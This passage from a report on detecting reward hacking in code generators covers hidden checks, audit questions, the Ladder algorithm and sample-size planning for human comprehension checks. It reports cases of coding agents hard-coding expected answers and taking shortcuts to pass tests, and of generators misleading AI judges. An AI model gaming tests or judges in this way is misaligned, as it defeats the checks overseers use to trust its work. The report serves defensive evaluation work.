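The number of safe checks can be very large as long as few of them reveal a large gap. More generally, Feldman and colleagues report that adding noise reduces the worst-case error for k checks on n items from √(k/n) to roughly k^(1/4)/√n. For 100 checks on 1,000 items, the error falls from about 0.32 to about 0.10.

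A team can use the same procedure for a human comprehension check, but the formal guarantee requires far too many items. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that every score reported over 100 checks is within 10 points of the truth, with a budget of one large gap. It would need about 1.4 million items, even by the less demanding of the paper's two sample-size formulas. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation, and the procedure still prevented the false 63% result.

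A gaming check often needs only a yes-or-no result, such as whether comprehension has fallen by more than 10 points. A second algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, returns results of this kind and stops after a set number of alarms. With 20 checks and at most two alarms, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible patterns of alarms. If a check chosen in advance would raise a false alarm once in 10,000 times, the twentieth adaptive check will do so at most 211 times as often, which is at most 2.1% of the time. Exact scores reveal far more, because a score out of 200 has 201 possible values and two such scores allow more than 40,000 combinations.

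### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The algorithm releases a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so the team can't learn from small fluctuations. With a margin of 5 points, a score between 0% and 100% can improve at most 20 times, no matter how many submissions the team makes.

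The table compares the worst-case formulas for 1,000 items, again without their constants.

| Checks (k) | Chosen in advance | Adaptive, exact scores | Adaptive, with noise | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | Over 1 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The Ladder's error grows very slowly, but its formula offers no advantage over exact scores for the first few checks. The formula also covers only the best score so far, while the others cover every score.

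Withholding small changes seems to do participants little harm. Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings were almost the same as with exact scores. This version sets its own margin by comparing two submissions item by item, and releases a score if the average improvement exceeds one standard error of the differences. For example, if a new generator's code improves comprehension by an average of 4 points over 100 functions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 3 points and the Ladder would release the result. It would withhold an improvement of 2 points. One standard error is a lenient test. A generator with no real improvement would pass it about one time in six, so a team may prefer two standard errors.

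Running many agents in parallel weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that a participant with *M* accounts can force the organizer to use about *M* times as many items to keep the same accuracy. Ten agents with separate Ladders could cause the same problem if their developers share results, so they should all have to beat the same record.

A gaming check also needs something that the Ladder lacks, because the Ladder never reports a decline. Combining it with an alarm gives a team five rules for releasing readability results:

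1. Someone who doesn't work on the generator keeps the hidden functions, the questions and the full results.
2. Developers hear about an improvement only when it clearly exceeds the best earlier result. Otherwise they hear "no clear improvement".
3. They also hear when the hidden result falls clearly behind the open one, and each such alarm uses up part of a fixed budget.
4. Every decision that depends on a hidden result counts as a use, including a decision to stop training or keep a version, and all versions of the generator share one count.
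5. When the budget runs out, the team replaces the functions and questions.

These rules limit how well a generator can fit a particular set of functions. They can't fix a flaw in the measure that affects every function, such as when the same trick misleads a second AI judge every time.

### When uncertainty discourages gaming

Besides the statistical reason for secrecy, economists have studied another, which is that people may behave better when they don't know exactly what will count. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the exam questions.

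*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when this argument holds. In the model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. Pay depends on measured performance in both. If the employer announces the weights, the worker can concentrate on the easier task. Alternatively, the employer can announce that one of the two tasks will count more, but choose which one at random after the worker has acted.

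Suppose a worker is scored on choosing good names and organizing the code well, and can score either 12 on the easier task and 0 on the other, or 5 on each. If the worker knows that both tasks count equally, focusing on the easier one gives an average of 6 and splitting effort gives 5, so the worker focuses on the easier one. If only one randomly chosen task counts, focusing on one gives either 12 or 0, while splitting effort always gives 5. A worker who dislikes risk may then prefer the certain 5, even though focusing on one task still averages 6.

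In the model, the random scheme is worse than an announced one unless the worker knows something the employer doesn't about which task is easier, the worker dislikes risk enough to put effort into both tasks, and the employer gains enough from balanced effort. Even when all three conditions hold, the employer may have to pay the worker more to compensate for the added risk.

Two of these conditions plausibly fit a trained generator. Training can find easy ways, unknown to the team, to raise a score, and readers need both good names and good organization. But the generator has no comparable risk aversion, because training mainly reinforces whatever scores higher on average. In this example, training would tend to favor the gamble. This is consistent with Yang, Guo and colleagues' experiment, in which dropping criteria at random had limited benefit. Hidden weights that never change help even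 less, since the generator can learn them from its rewards.

A team can get balanced effort from a generator without secrecy by rewarding the lower of the two scores. A generator that concentrates its effort on one measure then earns 0, and one that balances its effort earns 5. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently complex announced contracts would outperform their random scheme, but they consider only simple pay formulas, partly because people find complex ones hard to understand. A generator doesn't need to understand the formula that produces its reward. The argument for secrecy therefore applies better to the people who build generators, such as a company that could lose a contract over one bad result, than to the generators themselves.

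In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) considers what to announce when an examiner can't test everything, and compares the problem to placing police on roads. Suppose there are ten roads, enough police for two and a fine of $100. If drivers don't know where the police are, speeding on any road carries an expected fine of $20. Drivers who value speeding at $15 will then obey the limit everywhere, so secrecy works. Drivers who value it at $30 will speed everywhere if the locations are secret, so announcing them at least makes these drivers slow down on two roads.

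For the same reason, Lazear recommends telling students who find learning hard exactly what a test requires. A team might likewise give a weak generator a short, explicit list of readability requirements, because a broad standard might produce no improvement.

Lazear's argument applies only when checking is scarce. Human comprehension checks are scarce, but a program can compute every complexity and documentation metric on every function, so there is little reason to hide which metrics will count. The argument also assumes that people respond to the threat of a check. An agent might respond if its instructions include "reviewers may test any part of this code", but training changes a generator only through the scores it receives.

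### Audit questions in school tests

Schools have a long history of rising test scores that overstate what students have learned. Researchers usually detect this by comparing scores on a high-stakes test with scores on a low-stakes one, such as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) in the United States. But Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, point out that NAEP covers only three grades, doesn't run every year and uses a different scale. Students may also try less hard when a test doesn't count.

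Koretz and Béguin propose putting unfamiliar audit questions into the high-stakes test. Some would cover important material that the test normally omits, and others would present familiar material in an unfamiliar form. For example, a test-preparation book advised students in Massachusetts to memorize the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually had whole-number answers. A question about a right triangle with different side ratios would test whether students could apply the theorem. If scores rise on the usual questions but not on the audit questions, the gain probably comes from test preparation.

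The same method could detect a generator that has adapted to a standard comprehension quiz. Suppose the quiz on the shipping function usually tests whether readers can predict what would happen if the free-shipping limit changed. One audit question could cover the charge for heavy orders, which is normally left out of the quiz. Another could test the usual rule in a new form, by having readers decide which of two orders costs more to ship. The same readers answer the usual questions and the audit questions in one session, so differences in skill and effort largely cancel out.

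| | First round | Later round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual questions | 60% correct | 75% correct | +15 points |
| Audit questions | 50% correct | 51% correct | +1 point |

In this invented example, the 14-point difference between the gains would suggest gaming. But with 100 independent answers in each of the four cells, the standard error of that difference would be about 10 points, so the team would need several times as many answers to be confident.

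*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of audit questions, on mathematics tests in three grades where researchers had already documented inflation. The questions worked as expected in many of the trials, but several results showed no effect. Briggs (2010) had objected to the original proposal in *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. A software team can use audit questions within an experiment because it can easily assign readers at random to different versions of a function, whereas schools can rarely assign teaching methods at random.

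### Hidden tests for cheating on code

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, tested whether hidden checks catch coding agents that cheat. The researchers gave agents 154 hard programming problems, with test files the agents could read and edit, and secretly held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests. An agent that copied expected answers from the visible tests would probably fail some of the hidden ones. AI judges also examined the submitted code, and people reviewed the cases the automated methods flagged.

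Fourteen submissions from OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Reviewers classed seven of these as cheating and three as shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's other solutions were also shortcuts, but they passed every visible and hidden test.

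The AI judges did better. On the 290 submissions from Codex and Claude Code for problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added "only minimal improvement". The judges may be slightly less accurate than these results suggest, because people reviewed few of the submissions that no method had flagged.

This result doesn't mean that AI judges can replace hidden measures of readability. A judge can detect copied answers in the code, but not whether a person will misunderstand a function. Gabor and colleagues also note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger codebases. Hidden tests cost less to run than judges, and text that manipulates a judge doesn't affect them.

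The hidden tests probably added so little partly because they were drawn at random from the same set as the visible ones. If that set had few large inputs, so did the hidden tests, and a shortcut that failed only on large inputs could pass both. Koretz and Béguin's audit questions avoid this weakness because they are deliberately different from the usual ones. A readability team should also make its hidden questions different in kind from the visible ones, since ten hidden questions from the same template would detect memorized answers but not code that suits the template.

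### Fairness and disclosure

Developers can reasonably object to hidden standards because they can't prepare for requirements they don't know, and they can't easily challenge a result without seeing the question. Mistakes in a measure can also last longer when fewer people can inspect it. In EvilGenie, nine problems had tests that contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several valid answers, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. The numbers are very small, but there is some evidence here that an unfair test can encourage the behavior it is supposed to detect.

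Full disclosure also has drawbacks. Ederer and colleagues describe how *U.S. News* published the formula for its law school rankings, and some schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their students' median test scores. The magazine later said it would no longer fully disclose its methods.

Students usually know the syllabus and can practice on old exam papers, but they do not see the next paper in advance. A team can make a similar compromise by disclosing its readability standard and past checks while keeping the next check undisclosed.

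| Information | When developers see it |
|---|---|
| The goal and the written standard | From the start |
| The kinds of question, with examples | From the start |
| The functions, questions and exact scores in current use | After the team retires them |
| The question and answer key behind a disputed result | On appeal, after which the team retires the question |

Releasing retired questions lets developers find wrong answers and see whether the questions matched the stated goal. If an appeal succeeds, the team should correct every result that used the question. Each appeal uses up a question, so the team needs replacements ready. The stakes are lower if hidden results decide only whether to keep or retrain a generator, and never whether to accept an individual developer's work.

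The compromise fails if new questions closely resemble the retired ones. Koretz and Béguin found that school tests often repeat both content and style from year to year, which is why test-preparation books can predict them. Published questions can also end up in a later generator's training data. Before using a new set, the team can try it on code from a generator selected for high scores on the retired questions. If that code does much better than ordinary code on the new questions but no better on audit questions written in a different style, the new set is too similar to the old one.

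## A checking plan with its sample sizes and costs

Suppose a team trains a code generator with a readability score as part of its reward, and the score rises from 70 to 82 out of 100. To find out whether the code has become clearer, the team gives the same programming tasks to the trained model and to a copy saved from before the readability training. The earlier model writes the ordinary version of each function, and the later model writes the optimized version. The team uses only pairs in which both versions pass the same tests.

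The case is invented, and every number in this table is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct answers about ordinary code | 75% |
| Smallest change worth acting on | 10 percentage points |
| Answers per reader | 10 |
| Correlation between answers from the same reader | 0.1 |
| Time per answer or paired comparison | 10 minutes |
| Cost of a reader's time | $60 an hour, or $10 per answer |
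| Paired comparisons that end in a tie | 30% |

A real team would take most of these values from a small pilot. A pilot can't determine the smallest change worth acting on, because that depends on how much misunderstanding the team can tolerate.

The team also has to choose its main outcome before it sees any results. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) concludes that different comprehension measures do not correlate with each other, so a team that collected several could pick whichever supported its view. In this plan, the main outcome is the percentage of correct answers, and the second is answer time.

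### How many answers the questions need

The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally clear, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point change (80% power).

These two choices determine the sample size. To be significant at 5%, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84). More answers make the standard error smaller, so the team needs enough answers to make 10 points equal 2.8 standard errors.

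Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give this formula for the number of answers per version:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true percentages, written as decimals, and p̄ is their average. For a fall from 75% to 65%, the formula gives (1.96√0.42 + 0.842√0.415)² / 0.01, or about 329.

| True change in correct answers | Answers per version | Total |
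|---|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | 329 | 658 |
| 75% to 70% | 1,251 | 2,502 |
| 75% to 85% | 250 | 500 |
| 50% to 40% | 388 | 776 |

Halving the change nearly quadruples the requirement. The starting percentage matters much less, so a rough pilot estimate of it is good enough.

The check is better at detecting harm than at confirming a modest improvement. In the pooled experiments on cognitive complexity, correctness was only about 0.13 standard deviations higher for code that was one standard deviation simpler. If we also assume that average correctness has a standard deviation of 20 points across functions, the difference is 2.6 points. Detecting it would take about 4,200 answers per version and cost $84,000 in total.

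A result with no significant difference therefore doesn't establish gaming. With 329 answers per version, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side of the observed difference. If the observed difference were zero, a 10-point change in either direction would be unlikely, but a 2.6-point gain would still be quite possible. A gain is more likely to show up in answer times.

When a team can't afford the full sample, Hickey and colleagues suggest starting with the sample size it can afford and calculating what that sample can detect. With 400 answers in total, the chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 65% is about 59%.

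### Why paired review needs fewer comparisons

If two versions are equally clear, each should win half of the untied comparisons in a paired review. Detecting a true preference of 60% takes about 194 of them:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842√(0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 194

To detect a 10-point difference, the comprehension check needs 658 answers in total and the paired review needs 194. The comprehension check estimates two percentages, while the paired review estimates only one and compares it with a fixed 50%, which reduces the requirement from 329 answers to 194. The comprehension check also needs 329 answers for each version, whereas each paired comparison covers both.

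Paired review measures only preference, so its smaller sample doesn't make it a cheaper way to measure understanding. The two 10-point differences also aren't equivalent, because a small improvement in layout might win 60% of comparisons without changing any comprehension answers.

### Readers who answer more than once

These sample sizes assume independent answers. But a skilled reader tends to get many questions right, so ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from ten people.

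If each reader sees only one version, the team has to multiply its sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per reader and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same reader. With ten answers per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which raises the required sample from 658 answers to about 1,250.

The team can avoid this increase with the design described earlier for comprehension questions, in which every reader gets five optimized and five ordinary functions and differences in skill largely cancel out. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derive a general formula that covers both designs. When every reader sees the two versions equally often, the multiplier is 1 − ρ, or 0.9 in this case. (They derived it for continuous outcomes, so it is an approximation for right and wrong answers.)

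| Correlation between a reader's answers | Total answers, one version per reader | Total answers, both versions per reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 658 | 658 |
| 0.1 | 1,250 | 592 |
| 0.2 | 1,842 | 526 |

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is wide. Programmers differ greatly in skill, so the correlation could be higher for code, which would make the second design even more attractive.

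Each reader's questions have to be split almost evenly between the two versions. If each reader answered seven questions about one version and three about the other, Vierron and Giraudeau's formula would give a multiplier of 1.06, which eliminates the advantage. Readers who quit halfway can cause such an imbalance. Feitelson warns that discouraged readers may drop out, leaving only the more successful ones to answer the last questions. Alternating the versions within each session helps keep the split even when readers quit early.

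Designs like this one, in which each participant sees every condition, have been the most common since 2010, according to *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*. But they are easy to analyze badly. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) examined 67 software experiments in which participants received the conditions in different orders. Participants can improve with practice or get tired, one order may be better than another, and the first condition can affect performance in the second. Only about 3% of the experiments included this last effect, called carryover, in their analysis.

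A reader who discovers that a vague helper such as "process" hides an important rule may check such helpers more carefully in the next function. Medical researchers can limit this kind of carryover by waiting for a drug to leave the body before they start the next treatment, but programmers can't unlearn what they have read. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) found in simulations that giving each participant both treatments still had more power than giving each participant only one when there was carryover, but the advantage was smaller.

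Frattini and colleagues recommend a linear mixed model, a regression that estimates the effect of the version while accounting for differences between readers and for the order of the tasks. The team can also include the function in the model, because some functions are harder than others.

Their review also shows that most experiments are small, with a median of 21 participants. If 21 readers each answered ten questions, this team's design would have less than a 40% chance of detecting a 10-point fall.

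Adding readers can't make up for testing too few functions, because optimization might make one function much harder to understand and leave another unchanged. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across functions.

| Functions | Readers | Answers | Chance of detecting an average fall of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 39% |
| 60 | 60 | 600 | 70% |
| 80 | 80 | 800 | 82% |

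The team chooses the last plan. Each reader answers questions about ten of the 80 functions, and each function gets five answers per version.

### Hours and money

Ten minutes and $10 per answer are in line with the time limit and top payment in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. That experiment and their question-answering experiments took 150 hours of human work in total.

| Check | Size | Reader hours | Cost | Difference it can detect with about 80% power |
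|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, independent answers | 658 answers | 110 | $6,580 | 10 points |
| Comprehension, independent answers | 2,502 answers | 417 | $25,020 | 5 points |
| Comprehension, one version per reader | 1,250 answers | 208 | $12,500 | 10 points |
| Comprehension, chosen plan | 800 answers | 133 | $8,000 | 10 points |
| Paired review, independent choices | 277 pairs | 46 | $2,770 | 60% preference |
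| Paired review, ten pairs per reviewer | 444 pairs | 74 | $4,440 | 60% preference |
| Newcomers modify the code | 75 people | 188 | $11,250 | 0.66 standard deviations in time |

The paired-review figures include enough extra pairs to replace the 30% that end in ties. Having each reviewer judge several pairs also raises the number of pairs needed, because a reviewer who likes comments will tend to choose the commented version every time. With seven untied choices per reviewer and the same correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.6.

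Writing 80 questions at half an hour per function takes 40 hours and raises the cost of the chosen plan to $10,400. If the team expects 10% of its readers to drop out, it should recruit 80/0.9, or 89 people.

Recruitment may be the harder part. The modification check in the table assumes two and a half hours per person and as many participants as the second phase of Borg and colleagues' trial. Borg and colleagues received 449 valid questionnaires from volunteers but ended up with 151 participants across both phases. A company could instead ask its own developers who haven't worked on the code.

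### Detection delay

If the team collected 40 answers a week, it would need more than 16 weeks to reach 658, even if all the answers were independent.

Training is much faster. The longest runs in Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges took about five days, so 23 could run back to back in that time. In Lyu and colleagues' small math experiments, exploitation probably began within an hour. Weekly sampling could not have influenced training in either case.

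Slow sampling also mixes answers about different models. If the team releases a new model every month, 16 weeks of answers cover about four models. Answers about the first three would dilute the evidence of a serious problem in the latest one.

Most of the delay comes from scheduling. The chosen plan takes each reader less than two hours, plus a practice task, so 80 readers could finish within a few days if the team recruited them in advance. The team should therefore freeze a model before release and collect all the answers at once. Weekly sampling is more useful for code already in use, where three changes can shorten the delay.

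#### Sampling where the score rose most

If gaming affects only some functions, a random sample uses many answers on unaffected ones. Suppose that optimization lowers correct answers from 75% to 55% for one function in four and has no effect on the others. The average fall is 5 percentage points, which takes 1,251 answers per version to detect. If the team could sample only the affected functions, it would need 89 answers per version. At 40 answers a week, the wait would fall from more than a year to about four and a half weeks.

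The team doesn't know which functions are affected, but it makes sense to check those whose readability scores rose the most. Even if only half of the selected functions are affected, the average fall across them is 10 points and the required sample size is 329 per version.

This sample can show that the score rewards harmful edits, but it can't measure how clear the generator's code is overall. The team should also keep some random sampling, perhaps 10 of the 40 weekly answers, in case the harm is in code this sample misses.

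#### Automated measures as a first alarm

An automated measure kept out of training can check every saved version of the model. Yang and colleagues did this in their experiments with rotating criteria. They list prices for their stronger judge of $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $15 per million written. At those prices, a rating that took 2,000 tokens of reading and 300 of writing would cost about one cent. Checking 200 functions would cost about $2, one fifth of the price of a human answer.

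In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the stronger judge's score fell only a few points after its peak, a drop that noise could easily hide. But the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. A widening gap is a useful early warning, although it can also occur while both scores are still rising.

This kind of alarm would have worked for the analyzer loop in Kadam's experiment but would have missed the gaming in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the models misled the second judge too. The team therefore still needs human readers before release.

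#### A test that allows repeated looks

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable if a team checks its results every week as answers come in, because each look is another chance for a false alarm. Testing ten times at even intervals, with a 5% threshold each time, raises the overall chance of a false alarm to about 19%.

*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) describes a test that avoids this problem. In the simplest form of the test, the team starts with an evidence score of 1 and collects answers in pairs, one about each version. After each pair, the team multiplies the score by a number that depends on which answers were right.

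To choose these numbers, the team compares the possibility that 75% of readers understand the ordinary version and 65% understand the optimized one with the possibility that 70% understand each. If one reader gets the ordinary version right and another gets the optimized version wrong, the multiplier is (0.75/0.70) × (0.35/0.30) = 1.25.

| Ordinary version | Optimized version | Multiply the evidence score by |
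|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.99 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.25 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.77 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.97 |

The team raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20. If the versions don't differ, the score is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes bets that are fair or slightly unfavorable. The chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however many bets there are. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the team checks the score after every pair and stops whenever it likes. This limit holds even if the guesses of 75% and 65% are wrong, though poor guesses can delay a real alarm.

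The time saved depends on the size of the fall. By a normal approximation, if the true percentages are 75% and 65%, the alarm comes within about 200 pairs (400 answers) half of the time, which takes ten weeks instead of 16. If only 55% understand the optimized version, the alarm takes about 90 pairs on average, or four and a half weeks.

However, an unlucky series can last longer than a fixed test. Reaching 80% power to detect the 10-point fall takes up to about 370 pairs, or 740 answers, compared with 658 for the fixed test. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows that the extra answers are avoidable in principle, by constructing sequential tests that match a conventional test once the planned sample is complete, but the gambling version is easier to explain and calculate.

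The team can also combine evidence across batches by multiplying their scores. If one batch of answers scores 4 and a new batch scores 6, the combined score is 24, which is enough for an alarm. Turner and colleagues point out that this is valid even when the first result influenced the decision to collect more data. The batches have to test the same claim, so the team should start again from 1 when it releases a new generator.

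The simple method needs a new reader for every answer. If each reader answers ten questions instead, the team can treat the whole session as one bet. It assigns the code versions at random, then multiplies the evidence score by 1.2 if the reader does better on the ordinary versions and by 0.8 if they do better on the optimized ones. Ties leave the score unchanged. The bet is fair because the two results are equally likely if the versions don't differ.

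A low evidence score doesn't show that the code is clear. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that, in the simplest case, tests of this kind are equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential test without its lower limit for concluding that there is no difference. The team should decide in advance when to stop collecting answers, then report the estimated difference and its uncertainty.

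### The team's decision

Suppose the 80 readers answer 75% of questions correctly about ordinary code and 66% about optimized code. Under the assumptions above, the 95% confidence interval for this 9-point drop is about 2 to 16 points. Suppose also that the readers compare some pairs after finishing the questions, and prefer the optimized version in 60% of untied cases.

The optimized code looks clearer but is harder to understand, so the team removes the readability score from the reward and returns to the earlier model. The team can still record the score, because a metric that no longer influences the generator may be useful for describing its code.

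A fall of 3 points would have been harder to act on. The interval would run from a fall of about 10 points to a gain of about 4, so the optimized code might be slightly clearer or considerably worse. The team could delay the release and collect more answers from new readers, using a sequential test planned in advance. It could also reasonably drop the score, even without proof of gaming, if two releases in a row brought no improvement in answers, time or preference.

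The table gives the full plan. The pilot before training is small, so it can reliably detect only a very large fall of about 25 points or more. Checks on merged code must compare it with an ordinary version, which the earlier model can write from the same task. Hidden questions become less useful as the team bases decisions on them, so the cost of the human checks includes replacing these questions over time.

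| Stage | Check | Approximate cost | Response to a warning | Result that should retire the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Select code for high scores, look for harmful edits, and give ten readers ten questions each | $1,000, plus question writing | Repair the metric and repeat the check | The metric still rewards a harmful edit after repair, or correct answers fall significantly |
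| Each checkpoint | Have a separate AI judge rate 200 functions and compute measures kept out of training | $2 | If the readability score rises while the held-out score falls at two checkpoints in a row, pause training and send code to readers | None; an automated alarm needs human confirmation |
| Before release | Give 80 readers comprehension questions on 80 functions, then a few paired comparisons | $10,400, plus the comparisons | Delay the release if the result is unclear | Correct answers fall and the 95% interval excludes zero |
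| Merged code | Collect 40 answers a week, mostly where the score rose most, and update a sequential test | $400 a week, plus question writing | Inspect the functions that readers misunderstand | The evidence score reaches 20 |
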